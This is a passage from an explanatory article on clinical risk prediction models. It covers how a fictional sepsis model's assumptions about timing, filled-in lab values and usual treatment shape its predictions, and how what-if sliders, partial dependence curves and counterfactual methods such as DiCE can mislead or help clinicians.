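The label for the fictional sepsis model had only the phrase "the risk of sepsis in adult ward patients", without the period covered or the point in the stay from which it is measured. Of the 12,000 admissions behind the model, 840 (7%) involved sepsis. Suppose that 600 of those cases began in the first two days. The average risk on arrival is then 7% for the whole stay but 5% for the first two days. For a patient who reaches the third day without sepsis, the average risk for the rest of the stay is 240 in 11,400, or 2.1%,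 assuming that nobody has gone home yet.

If the developers fitted the model to measurements from the day of arrival, the man's 25% applies only on that day. Entering the same age, lactate and heart rate on the third day gives 25% again, because the formula does not include time. If his risk had fallen in line with the average, it would be about 7.5% by then. Users of the INFLUENCE tool for breast cancer made a similar mistake about timing.

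A line such as "risk during this stay, from values on arrival" would prevent the mistake. A physician might also want to choose a shorter period from a menu. That works only if the developers trained the model for each period offered, because the software can't divide the risk evenly over the days. In the example, more than two thirds of the cases came in the first two days.

### Values the software filled in

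Suppose nobody has measured the man's lactate. The model can't run without a number, so the software fills in 1.2, a normal value, assuming that a worried doctor would have ordered the test. Then z = −7.0 + 2.1 + 1.08 + 2.0 = −1.82, and his risk is 14%. With a measured lactate of 2.0 it was 25%. Filling in 1.8, the average in the training data, would give 22%. A physician who sees only "14%" can't tell that it depends on an assumed lactate value. A better screen might look like this.

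| Item | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 70 | Patient record |
| Heart rate | 100 | Measured at 21:40 |
| Lactate | **1.2 (filled in)** | Not measured; normal value assumed |
| Risk of sepsis | 14% | 10% if lactate is 0.8, 45% if it is 3.0 |

The range in the bottom row shows how much the predicted risk depends on the missing test. The interface could also calculate the lactate level that would trigger the alarm. A risk of 40% corresponds to z = −0.41, and z is −2.9 with age and heart rate but no lactate, so lactate would have to be (2.9 − 0.41) / 0.9, or about 2.8. If the physician thinks a lactate of 2.8 is plausible, she should order the test. She could also enter her own guess, which the screen should keep marking as a guess.

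Marking the current patient's values is not enough if the developers filled gaps in the training data badly. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) examines a model that predicts death in intensive care. One input was the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs get oxygen into the blood. Clinicians often skip this measurement when a patient's oxygen is obviously fine, and 60% of the patients had no value. Each missing value was replaced with the average of the measured ones, about 323.

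Most patients with a recorded ratio of 323 were therefore untested people with healthy lungs, and the model learned to treat 323 as safe. A patient whose ratio really is 323 has impaired lungs, but the model gives him a misleadingly low risk. The screen doesn't mark his value, because it is a genuine measurement. The error also lowers the model's overall accuracy only slightly, because the prediction is right for the 60%. Two more elaborate methods, which estimate each missing value from the patient's other data or from similar patients, distorted predictions over a wider range of ratios.

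The same researchers also found that 91% of the records in a pneumonia dataset had no heart rate and showed it as zero, apparently because staff had considered it normal. No patient in the data had a recorded rate between about 40 and 120. The model predicted a lower risk for a heart rate of "zero" than for a normal one. The difference was 0.26 on the scale that the fictional model calls z, so a nurse who measured and entered a normal pulse would have raised the patient's predicted odds of dying by about 30%. An interface for such a model should state that a blank heart rate means "assumed normal", and should probably refuse values in the range where the model has no data.

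Clinicians have their own ways of handling missing values. Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024), in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, surveyed 55 people at French trauma centres, mostly doctors, though only 20 completed the questionnaire. The survey described a patient at risk of shock from blood loss, with one value missing, and presented three simple models. When it supplied the average haemoglobin in the dataset, almost all of the 23 who answered said this neither influenced nor helped their decision. One objected that each patient is unique. Most preferred to estimate the missing value themselves from the patient's other clinical information, and some said that when a value is missing from an existing score, they assume the worst.

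One respondent asked for software to mark filled-in values, ideally with their uncertainty, so that clinicians could compare predictions made with and without them. The table above does roughly that. But a doctor's estimate of a missing value, based on the patient's other information, isn't necessarily better than the software's, and the survey did not compare their accuracy.

### What care the patient will receive

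*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the mid-1990s project that produced the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as safer. The project aimed to help decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. Patients with asthma in the data had usually gone straight to intensive care, so the low predicted risk was accurate for patients with asthma who would get the same care, but not for any whom a hospital sent home because of the prediction.

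Whether such a model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls a pneumonia model with this pattern good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, whereas a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know what would happen without the treatment.

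Suppose 100 past patients had the same age, lactate and heart rate as the man with the chest infection, and 25 of them developed sepsis. Of the 60 who got antibiotics on the first evening, 7 (12%) developed sepsis. Of the 40 who got none, 18 (45%) did. The model's 25% is a correct estimate of his risk under usual care. But if the physician is wondering whether he needs antibiotics, the relevant figure is 45%, which is above the alarm threshold. Even that is probably too low, because doctors tend to give antibiotics to the patients who look sickest, so the 40 who got none were probably healthier already.

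*Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) criticizes many prediction models on websites and apps for leaving it unclear which of these risks they estimate. A model could also estimate other risks, such as that of the event happening before any treatment starts. Developers cannot estimate the untreated risk simply by leaving out everyone on treatment at the beginning, because some of the others will start treatment later.

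Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, tested this with simulated patients, for whom they knew the true risk without treatment. Three models underestimated that risk in every scenario: one that ignored treatment, one fitted only to patients who were untreated at the start, and one that used initial treatment as an input. The method that avoided this error gives extra weight to patients who stayed untreated when similar patients usually got treatment. With real patients, it depends on records that include the reasons doctors treated some and not others.

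Simulations can't show how large the error is in any particular clinical tool, but its direction is worrying because a treatment that works lowers the recorded risk of the patients who get it. That low risk then looks like a reason to withhold the treatment.

*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) recommends that developers state the role of treatment alongside a model's intended use, separating treatment already under way from treatment started at or after the time of the prediction. For the man on the ward, the screen could read "25% with usual care. Of 100 similar patients, 60 had antibiotics on the first evening." If the physician then asks about the man's risk without antibiotics, the software should give an estimate only if it has a model built for that question. Otherwise it should display a message that it can't answer, because unticking a treatment box in an ordinary model does not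 show what withholding the treatment would do.

The paper also suggests using some models for purposes such as care planning but not for treatment decisions. This restriction is sensible for a long-term prognosis, but not for a sepsis alarm, which is meant to prompt treatment.

### Whether the past is still a guide

A model fitted to admissions from 2017 to 2019 assumes that the hospital still works as it did then. The pneumonia model could stay accurate as long as staff left normal heart rates blank. If the hospital bought monitors that recorded every pulse, the predictions would immediately get worse, even if the patients were the same. Caruana and colleagues also noticed a small jump in the risk of death at age 67. They suggested that retirement might explain it, since people who stopped work at around 65 in the 1990s may have changed their activity or health insurance. If so, the jump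 might not apply to patients who retire later.

Using the model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose the sepsis alarm goes off for 100 patients whose risk is 60%. Without the alarm, 60 would develop sepsis, but prompt treatment prevents 30 of those cases. The records now show sepsis in 30 of the 100 patients, so the model appears to have overestimated their risk. If the developers refit it to these records, it will predict a 30% risk for such patients. That is below the 40% threshold, so the alarm will stop going off for them, and they will lose the early treatment that had prevented half the cases.

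Researchers who test a model already in use have to allow for the effects of the care its predictions prompt. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of the extra-help programme on their health measures. If the programme had quickly made patients healthier, it would have been hard to judge the scores against those measures.

A model's use can also make its predictions come true. In a letter about federal rules, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes a model at the University of California San Francisco that flagged patients likely to miss an appointment so that the clinic could double-book their slots. This led to more double-booking for poor and marginalised patients. The department warns that such tools can create feedback loops. In this case, a patient who arrives to find the slot taken might be less likely to come back, and the missed visit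 would then seem to confirm the prediction.

The screen could show the dates of the training data, the date of the last check, and whether the alarm was already running when the hospital collected the data. A click could open a chart comparing predicted and actual cases month by month. This chart would be more useful to a hospital committee than to a physician on a night shift. The committee would still have to interpret it carefully, because a drop in cases after the alarm was introduced could mean that the model is out of date or that the alarm is working.

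### Whether a readable model reveals its assumptions

Some researchers prefer to build models that people can read instead of attaching statements to unreadable ones. Caruana and colleagues fitted such a model to data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. Each input has a curve showing how much it adds to the risk at each value, and a few pairs of inputs have a joint chart. The model adds up these contributions and converts the sum into a probability. Anyone can look at the entry for asthma, see that it lowers the predicted risk, and ask why.

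The researchers in the 1990s project had faced the same choice. On one of their datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, while a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the fictional sepsis model, had 0.77. They still decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they knew about the asthma pattern only because a separate, readable set of rules had revealed it. The network might have learned something equally dangerous, about pregnant women for instance, that nobody would have known to look for.

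The later readable model justified this caution. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer, possibly because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care. Inspecting the model also revealed the missing heart rates, which previous users of the data had not noticed, according to Chen and colleagues. In this case, the readable model was no less accurate than a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees and is much harder to read (AUC 0.857 versus 0.846).

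However, the weights in a formula don't show how the developers defined the outcome. The fictional sepsis model has only four numbers, and none of them shows whether the 840 cases came from billing codes or from blood cultures. If the cost algorithm had been a simple weighted sum, a doctor would probably have seen that diabetes and past hospital stays raised the score and found nothing wrong, because both are sensible predictors of illness and of spending.

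Treatment effects are noticeable only when they are large enough to look odd. The asthma pattern stood out because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If good care had made heart failure look a little less dangerous than it is, the model would still have counted it as raising the risk, and nobody would have questioned it. Noticing the problem also doesn't reveal the correct weight. Deleting the asthma term gives a risk that ignores asthma, and replacing it with a positive one requires somebody to decide how large it should be. Caruana and colleagues say that a model of this kind is not causal, and that experts have to work out the reasons behind its patterns.

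Readability also has practical limits. The same paper describes a hospital readmission model with 3,956 inputs, and the researchers could discuss only the six most important terms for each of three patients. Even simple models can confuse their users. Only 6 of the 20 French respondents who answered were correct about the logistic regression when a value was missing.

Readable models are still worth having, especially if they are as accurate as the alternatives, because developers and hospital committees can find problems they had not thought to ask about. But every model, readable or not, needs a written statement of the outcome and the assumed treatment.

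### Whether stating assumptions helps users

No published trial seems to have compared clinicians given a bare prediction with clinicians given the same prediction and its stated assumptions, although one may have been overlooked. The French survey comes closest, but it measured preferences for handling one kind of missing value in a made-up exercise, not whether marking a filled-in value led to better decisions.

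Rahman interviewed 14 clinicians about explanations of alerts, which are different from statements of what a prediction takes for granted. The clinicians did not much mind when two methods gave different reasons for the same alert, as long as the alert was accurate. This is reasonable for an alert that fires shortly before a patient visibly deteriorates. But relying on accuracy would not have protected anyone from the cost algorithm, which accurately predicted the wrong outcome.

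*The risks of risk assessment* calls for randomised trials that compare patients' outcomes between hospitals that use a model and hospitals that decide as before. Such a trial would test the model and its display together. To measure the effect of stating the assumptions, both groups would need the same model, with the assumptions shown to only one, and the cases would have to include patients for whom an assumption holds and patients for whom it fails. A note that the lactate value was filled in rather than measured should lead physicians to order the test when the result could change their decision. The note does more harm than good if it only makes them distrust every prediction, including those based on measured values.

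## Changing the inputs to see how the prediction moves

The simplest what-if control is a slider beside each input. When the physician drags the man's lactate from 2.0 to 3.0, the software copies his data, replaces that one value and runs the model on the copy. The model's weights don't change. The screen shows the new prediction, 45%, next to the original 25%.

Real models often have inputs that depend on other inputs, and these must be recalculated after an edit. If a model uses both weight and body-mass index, changing only the weight describes a patient who can't exist. The same applies to trends, such as the change in lactate since this morning. The screen should also mark every edited value and keep the original prediction in view, since a colleague who sees it later could mistake 45% for the man's actual risk.

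*PRAXA* (Gathani, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 141 publications on what-if analysis from leading venues in visual analytics and human-computer interaction. It found that most systems support only a single step, although users want to build one question on another. The physician might raise the lactate, see a prediction of 45%, and then want to know what a faster pulse would add. She can't find out if the software resets the patient's values after each change.

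She may also have different questions in mind when she moves the lactate slider to 3.0. She may want to know what the model would predict if a fresh sample came back at 3.0, or what his risk would be if he got worse tonight. She may move another slider to see what a treatment would do for him. The software does the same calculation each time, but the result is reliable only for the question about the fresh sample.

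### One input across its whole range

Instead of trying values one at a time, she could look at a curve of the man's risk at every lactate value. Statisticians call this an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve:

ICE(v) = f(v, x₋)

Here f is the model, v is the lactate value on the horizontal axis, and x₋ is the man's other inputs, which are held fixed. His curve passes through 12% at a lactate of 1.0, 25% at 2.0, 45% at 3.0 and 67% at 4.0, and it crosses the 40% alarm threshold at 2.77. If the repeat sample comes back at 2.2, she can see at once that it makes little difference.

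The average of such curves over all n patients in a dataset is the partial dependence (PD) curve:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ (i = 1 to n) f(v, x₋ᵢ)

To get one point on it, the software gives every patient the same lactate value, runs the model on all of them and averages the predictions. With three patients, the calculation looks like this.

| Patient | Risk at lactate 2.0 | Risk at lactate 3.0 | Rise in percentage points |
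|---|---|---|---|
| Age 40, heart rate 80 | 8% | 18% | 10 |
| Age 70, heart rate 100 (the man) | 25% | 45% | 20 |
| Age 85, heart rate 120 | 44% | 66% | 22 |
| Average | 26% | 43% | 17 |

The average helps a developer or hospital committee check whether the predicted risk rises with lactate, as it should. Such curves were part of the readable pneumonia model, and partial dependence is a rough substitute for them when a model is unreadable. At the bedside, the average can mislead, because none of the three patients has the average rise of 17 points.

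The average can also hide opposite effects. A more complicated model might predict that fever raises the risk for young patients but lowers it for old patients, if the sickest old patients in the training data had no fever. With equal numbers of young and old patients, the partial dependence curve for temperature could be flat, and a reader would conclude that temperature didn't matter. Drawing each patient's curve in grey behind the average would show the opposite effects.

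### When inputs move together

The man's curve keeps his heart rate at 100 while his lactate rises. If his infection gets worse, both will probably go up. With a lactate of 3.0 and a heart rate of 110, z is 0 and his risk is 50%, rather than the 45% on the curve.

Both figures are correct, but for different questions. The 45% applies if the laboratory reports a lactate of 3.0 while the monitor still shows a pulse of 100. The 50% is a better guess for a man who deteriorates overnight. A physician who uses the lactate slider to estimate his risk if he gets worse will underestimate it.

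The interface could offer to move related values together. The coverage check assumed a correlation of 0.5 between lactate and heart rate, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 15. On those figures, patients whose lactate is 1 unit higher have a heart rate that is on average about 9 beats a minute faster (0.5 × 15 / 0.8). The software could add this amount for each unit that someone raises the lactate slider. But the 9 beats come from comparing different patients. One patient's heart rate may rise by more than that as he gets worse, or hardly at all if he takes a beta blocker.

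Correlated inputs are a bigger problem for the partial dependence curve. To draw its right-hand end, the software gives every patient a high lactate, including those with a heart rate of 60, although hardly anyone in the data has both. The average then depends on predictions for kinds of patients that the model had few examples to learn from.

Accumulated local effects, an alternative to partial dependence, avoid most of this. The software takes only patients whose real lactate lies in a narrow band, such as 2.0 to 2.5. It changes each patient's lactate from the bottom of the band to the top and averages the changes in predicted risk. It repeats this for each band and adds up the averages to make a curve. No patient gets a lactate far from the real one. But the heart rates stay the same, so this curve is no better for working out what would happen if the man deteriorated.

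### Letting the software look for the change

Users can change an input with a slider and see the resulting prediction, or they can choose a prediction and have the software look for a change to the inputs that would produce it, which is called a counterfactual explanation.

An obvious question about the man on the ward is what would set off the alarm. On his curve, a rise in lactate alone would set it off at 2.77, where z is 0.69 higher. His heart rate alone would have to rise by 0.69 / 0.02, or about 35, to reach 135. A lactate of 2.4 with a heart rate of 117 would also set off the alarm, as would an age of 93. Infinitely many combinations would work, so the software needs a rule for choosing one.

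Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed choosing the patient x′ who solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real patient and y′ is the prediction the user asked about. The squared term is a penalty for missing that prediction, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and tries again until the prediction is close enough to y′. For the distance they used

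d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which measures how much input k typically varies in the data. Suppose it is 0.5 for lactate and 10 for heart rate. Raising lactate by 0.77 is then a distance of 1.5, and raising heart rate by 35 is a distance of 3.5. The mixed answer, with a lactate of 2.4 and a heart rate of 117, has a distance of 2.5. The software would report the lactate of 2.77 because it has the smallest distance.

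Adding up absolute differences tends to confine the change to one or two inputs. If the formula squared the scaled differences instead, the best answer would be a lactate of 2.64 with a heart rate of 106, which is harder to understand and no more useful. The distance also depends on which patients were in the data. On a ward where lactate hardly varied, with a MAD of 0.2, the lactate change would count as 3.9, and the software would report the heart rate of 135 instead, even though the man and the model's weights were the same.

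Wachter and colleagues tried the method on data used to predict diabetes in women of Pima heritage, with eight inputs including blood glucose, age and number of pregnancies. Each answer was a short sentence. One woman would have a score of 0.51 if her insulin two hours into a glucose test were 154.3. Another would need different values for both glucose and insulin to reach that score.

People can understand such a sentence without knowing how the model works, which is its main attraction. But they can easily assume that an input it doesn't mention has no effect. The man's answer mentions only lactate, although a fast enough pulse would also set off the alarm. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect.

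### Several answers instead of one

Because a single answer can be unhelpful, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, developed a method called DiCE that finds a set of k answers together. It minimises

(1/k) × Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) × Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K)

The cᵢ are the k answers. The first term penalizes answers that fail to change the prediction. This penalty disappears once an answer is safely past the threshold, so the term doesn't reward pushing the prediction any further. The second term keeps the answers close to the real patient's data, and the third rewards variety. K is a table whose entries are 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and its determinant is close to zero when two answers are nearly the same.

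With two answers, the determinant is 1 − 1 / (1 + dist)². Lactates of 2.77 and 2.80 are 0.06 apart on the scale used above, which gives a determinant of 0.11. The lactate of 2.77 and the heart rate of 135 are 5.0 apart, which gives 0.97. DiCE would therefore favor showing the physician one answer about lactate and one about heart rate, even though the heart rate answer is further from the real patient. The developers choose the two λs, which determine how much closeness to the real patient DiCE gives up for variety.

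Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets about income, loans, credit and bail. Nearly all the altered cases it produced changed the prediction, but for the more complex models they differed more from the original case than those produced by methods that ignored variety. A later review, *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), calls DiCE well suited to healthcare because it balances closeness, variety and feasibility. That may be true, but feasibility depends mostly on limits that somebody has to set. DiCE accepts a permitted range for each input and a list of the inputs it may change. For the sepsis model, a developer would at least hold the patient's age constant.

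Counterfactuals suit loan decisions better than sepsis predictions, because a rejected applicant can try to earn more or borrow less, while a patient cannot choose to have a lactate of 1.5. In the sepsis model, the counterfactual is mainly useful for showing how close the man is to triggering the alarm. The physician can ask the nurse to repeat the lactate in two hours and call her if it is 2.8 or higher.

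### Patients who could not exist

Before the diabetes example, Wachter and colleagues tried a cruder measure of the distance between real and suggested inputs on data about law students. For a student with a grade average of 2.7, on a scale that normally ends at 4, the software suggested 8.4. For another student, it suggested an average below zero. It also suggested fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1.

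Scaling each input by its spread returned the grades to a normal range. For race, the researchers ran the search once for each permitted value and kept the closer answer. In the diabetes example, they also limited every input to its range in the training data.

Limits on single inputs don't prevent impossible combinations. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of advice to get a higher degree and become younger. With the diabetes data, a search might similarly suggest fewer pregnancies unless it has a rule that age and number of pregnancies never go down. Mothilal and colleagues propose filtering out answers that break known causal rules, but someone has to write those rules first.

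Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, describes a tool that lets the user change the inputs directly and decide what is plausible. A physician's judgment is often better than a list of rules. She may know, for example, that her patient takes a beta blocker and that his pulse won't reach 135. But a tool that accepts any value won't catch typing errors, and a patient using it at home may not know which combinations are possible. Blocking impossible values and only warning about unusual ones seems a reasonable compromise.

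An edited patient can be possible and still resemble nobody in the training data. If the physician raises the man's lactate to 5.0 and leaves his pulse at 100, the fictional model gives 83%. His Mahalanobis distance from the average patient was 0.67 before the edit and is 4.3 after it, well past the cut-off of 2.45. Because the training data has no similar patients, the prediction depends on the type of model. A weighted sum keeps rising smoothly, a set of decision trees usually levels off, and a neural network may do almost anything.

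The remedy is to rerun the coverage check on the patient's edited values after each change. The interface could draw the man's curve as a solid line up to a lactate of 3.7, where the distance rises above 2.45, and as a dotted line beyond it. This wouldn't settle the question about correlated inputs. With a lactate of 3.0, the man's distance is 1.5 if his heart rate stays at 100 and 1.6 if it rises to 110. Both edits pass the check, so she can't use it to tell which is more realistic for a man who is getting worse.

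### Answers that change from one search to the next

The search for a counterfactual usually starts from random values and improves them step by step. It can get stuck at an answer that is better than similar ones but isn't the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search several times and kept the best result, and suggested using the others as a varied set. A physician who runs the search twice could still be shown a change in lactate the first time and a change in heart rate the second, and might reasonably wonder which to believe.

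Using the same starting values every time makes the answer repeatable, but that answer may not be the best one. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) proposes a more robust version of DiCE. For a model with only a few inputs, it would be simpler to show one answer per input, for example lactate 2.77 or heart rate 135.

Excess precision is another source of instability. At a lactate of 2.7 the man's risk is 38% and the alarm stays off, while at 2.8 it is 41% and the alarm sounds. A small measurement error could determine whether the alarm sounds, so giving a figure of "2.77" overstates the certainty. A range, such as "2.8 or higher", is easier to use and less likely to change when the developers refit the model.

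Ranges may also affect how much people rely on a system. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who saw counterfactuals as ranges relied on the system significantly more than people who saw no explanation. Counterfactuals with single values had no significant effect, and the effect of ranges disappeared when the researchers hid important inputs. Greater reliance is good only when the system is right, so the experiment justifies testing ranges with clinicians but doesn't prove that they help.

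### A lower score is not a treatment effect

Suppose the physician changes the heart rate entered for the man from 100 to 70, and his predicted risk falls from 25% to 15%. A beta blocker could slow his pulse to 70 within hours, but it would not treat his infection, and it could be dangerous if his heart was beating fast to keep up his blood pressure. A tired reader might still conclude from the lower prediction that the drug would protect him.

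The 15% is the risk for patients of his age and lactate whose pulse was 70 anyway, mostly because they were less ill. Statisticians distinguish this from the risk after someone intervenes:

P(sepsis | heart rate = 70) = 15%
P(sepsis | do(heart rate = 70)) = 25%

The "do" means that somebody sets the heart rate to 70, regardless of what it would have been. The 25% assumes that the drug itself neither helps nor harms. To get the second figure, developers need a causal model, which specifies what affects what. In a very simple one, the severity of the infection affects lactate, heart rate and the risk of sepsis, and heart rate has no effect of its own. If the infection gets worse, lactate and heart rate rise together, which is how the man reaches 50%. If a drug lowers his heart rate, the severity and the risk stay the same.

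Any input can mislead in this way. In the pneumonia model, ticking the box for asthma would lower a patient's predicted risk. Mothilal and colleagues found that DiCE, when applied to the income data, suggested getting married to earn more, probably because married people in the data earned more. Participants in the German heart-failure study who feared unnecessary blood transfusions were worried about the same mistake.

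Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out. One use they had in mind was finding errors in someone's data, where it makes sense to change one input at a time. If a nurse types a lactate of 20 instead of 2.0, the mistake doesn't affect the man's heart rate. They also thought an accurate causal model would be very hard to build and explain to lay people, though it might eventually help medical professionals choose an intervention. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) stresses that methods such as DiCE search a model trained on the data. Their answers are therefore true of the model but may not be true of the patient.

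Beretta explains that a causal model needs stronger assumptions than an ordinary prediction model, and that the data often can't test them. A causal model must also account for time, because actions take a while to have effects. Antibiotics given now won't lower a lactate value in the next five minutes, but moving a slider changes the prediction immediately.

Some remedies require only small changes to the interface. "If the measured heart rate were 70" is a better label than "Lower the heart rate to 70". The interface can also lock the boxes for treatments such as antibiotics, unless the developers have built a model for treatment decisions.

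### What a laboratory test could add

What-if queries are better justified when the missing fact is a test result. Ordering a lactate test doesn't change the man's lactate, so the physician can ask what she might learn from the result without assuming anything about causes.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, built a prototype called SepsisLab around this kind of question. They first interviewed six clinicians who had used the Epic sepsis model, all of whom ignored it. One emergency physician said that if her department relied on the model, it would usually diagnose sepsis three or four hours later than it did on its own. Epic's display showed how much each factor contributed to the score, but this breakdown was so deep in the interface that only one of the six knew about it. Clinicians probably wouldn't have used a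 what-if control in the same place either.

The clinicians wanted help earlier, when deciding which tests to order. SepsisLab uses a neural network designed for sequences of measurements and can run when many results are missing. It plots the patient's risk so far as a solid line and the predicted risk for the next four hours as a dashed line, with a grey band for the uncertainty. Above the plot, it lists the five missing tests that would reduce the uncertainty most. When the clinician selects one or more, a red line and band show how the results could change the prediction.

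In the fictional model, if lactate and heart rate were both missing, each would add uncertainty to z in proportion to its weight and its spread. This is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for lactate and 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 for heart rate. Lactate would therefore rank first, although taking a pulse is quicker and free.

A test can reduce uncertainty without changing a decision. For the man, the lactate result could decide whether the alarm sounds. For a 40-year-old with a heart rate of 80, any lactate between 0.8 and 3.0 gives a risk between 3% and 18%. The test would narrow that range, but the alarm would stay off whatever the result. An interface could mark the tests that might move a patient's risk across the alarm threshold, and leave the clinician to weigh them against the cost and the extra blood samples.

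In SepsisLab, the clinician chooses the test and the software estimates the result. This is quick, but she cannot enter a result she suspects. Six clinicians evaluated the prototype, liked it and said they would be interested in using it. It would take a much larger study to show whether SepsisLab leads to better choices of tests or earlier treatment.

### Controls for slower decisions

Clinicians treating sepsis have little time to explore a model's predictions, but nurses and physicians monitoring people at risk of diabetes have more. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard designed for them. It compares a patient's values with those of the other patients in the data and lets the user change the patient's values to see how the predicted risk responds. "Directive" means that the display should suggest an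 action to the user. Patients can change some of the inputs, such as weight, so the idea is closer to the loan example than to sepsis. But a patient who loses ten kilos won't necessarily have the same risk as someone who always weighed ten kilos less. Versions for lay users raise further problems.

A slider can also record how far a user disagrees with the model. *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022) describes a tool that showed users the model's causal explanations and let them change the probability of each of 13 abnormalities that might be causing the patient's illness. The researchers measured how far the users' values differed from the model's, as a sign of whether the explanations had convinced them. This measures acceptance more directly than a questionnaire, though a user who leaves a slider alone may agree with the model or may be in a hurry.

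Six of the 12 patterns in Sheng and colleagues' catalogue cover interaction, and the other six cover how an interface arranges information. Of the 43 papers they reviewed, 29 dealt with clinical diagnosis and eight with diagnosis from tissue samples. Only eight dealt with planning treatment, where users are most likely to mistake a recomputed risk for the effect of a drug. One of the systems, CarePre, combined risk prediction with exploring treatments. The published reasons for some patterns came from the designers' own views and not from users, so the reviewers interviewed health professionals about them.

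### Whether counterfactuals help people reject wrong predictions

A counterfactual might make a user think harder about a prediction before accepting it. Lee and Chew tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023) with seven therapists and ten students. The therapists had nearly 13 years of experience on average, and the students had no experience of stroke rehabilitation. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They judged how far the arm moved and whether the person compensated by leaning or lifting the shoulder.

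The researchers trained a neural network on 300 such videos from 15 survivors. Participants first judged each case alone, then saw the network's score and made a final decision. In one condition, a chart showed the three most important movement measurements according to SHAP. In the other, they saw the same chart plus sentences DiCE generated about how the measurements would have to change to alter the score. The researchers let DiCE change only measurements identified by SHAP, and kept the values within the range of normal movement. Everyone used both versions, with eight cases in each, chosen so that the network was right in three and wrong in five.

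Participants made 136 decisions with each version and got 29 more right with the counterfactuals. Lee and Chew describe this as a 21% reduction in over-reliance, but 29 is a net figure. With the counterfactuals, participants agreed with the network's wrong scores 39 fewer times, but they also agreed with its right scores 10 fewer times. The therapists' results look less favorable when the two groups of participants are separated.

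| Group | Drop in agreement when the network was wrong | Drop in agreement when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 decisions (31%) | 6 of 21 decisions (29%) |
| Students | 28 of 50 decisions (56%) | 4 of 30 decisions (13%) |

The students became better at telling wrong scores from right ones. The therapists seem to have become more sceptical of all the scores, which helped them only because the network was wrong in most of the cases. If they reacted the same way to a system that was right in 80 cases out of 100, they would avoid about 6 errors on the 20 wrong scores and make about 23 new ones on the 80 right scores. The study's percentages are very uncertain because they come from so few decisions, and people may treat a system differently when it is usually right. Still, the study is not evidence that counterfactuals would help experts working with an accurate model.

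Counterfactuals also didn't fully protect either group from the network's wrong scores. When the network was wrong, the therapists' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was lower than when they decided unaided, by 8.6 points with the chart alone and by 2.8 points with counterfactuals. The students' F1 score was lower by 18.0 and 14.0 points.

Participants rated their trust in the version with counterfactuals at 45 out of 100, against 74 for the chart alone. Lee and Chew consider the lower rating more appropriate because the network was right in only 37.5% of the cases. That is reasonable for these eight cases, although a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy. The lower rating may also reflect irritation, since participants found the counterfactuals more frustrating and less useful, and took 75 seconds per decision instead of 57. When asked which version they preferred, they split evenly.

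The chart was visual and the counterfactuals were extra text, so the study can't separate the effect of the what-if information from the effect of having more to read. Lee and Chew suggest that a graphical version might be easier to use. Participants also couldn't change the inputs themselves. People who choose their own what-if questions might examine a prediction more carefully, or they might keep changing the inputs until the prediction matches their own opinion.

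## Asking questions in ordinary language

A user who can type a question doesn't have to know which slider or chart would answer it. Suppose a doctor opens a 58-year-old woman's record in a tool that predicts heart disease and types "what if her blood pressure were normal?" The answer should come from the same prediction model a slider would use. The chat software only has to turn the question into a command for that model and display the result.

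### From a sentence to a calculation

The software first works out what the words refer to. "Her" means the patient under discussion, so it takes the number 42 from earlier in the conversation. "Blood pressure" has to become the name of one of the model's inputs, which in a widely used heart-disease dataset is *trestbps*, the resting blood pressure. "Normal" has to become a number, say 120. The result is a function call, a short command that names a piece of code and gives the values to run it with:

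what_if(patient_id=42, trestbps=120)

The software then reruns the prediction model with her blood pressure changed from 160 to 120, as it would for a slider, and puts the numbers into a ready-made sentence, such as "With a resting blood pressure of 120 instead of 160, the predicted risk is 48% instead of 61%" (these figures are invented).

The software, not the doctor, chose 120 as the value for "normal". If it had chosen 130, the answer might have been different, especially with a decision tree, whose predictions jump at certain values. The displayed sentence should therefore include the number. Ordinary language also makes it easy to ask about treatment by accident. "What if we got her blood pressure down to 120?" would probably produce the same command, but the recomputed risk doesn't show what a drug would do for her.

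### Two ways to translate a question

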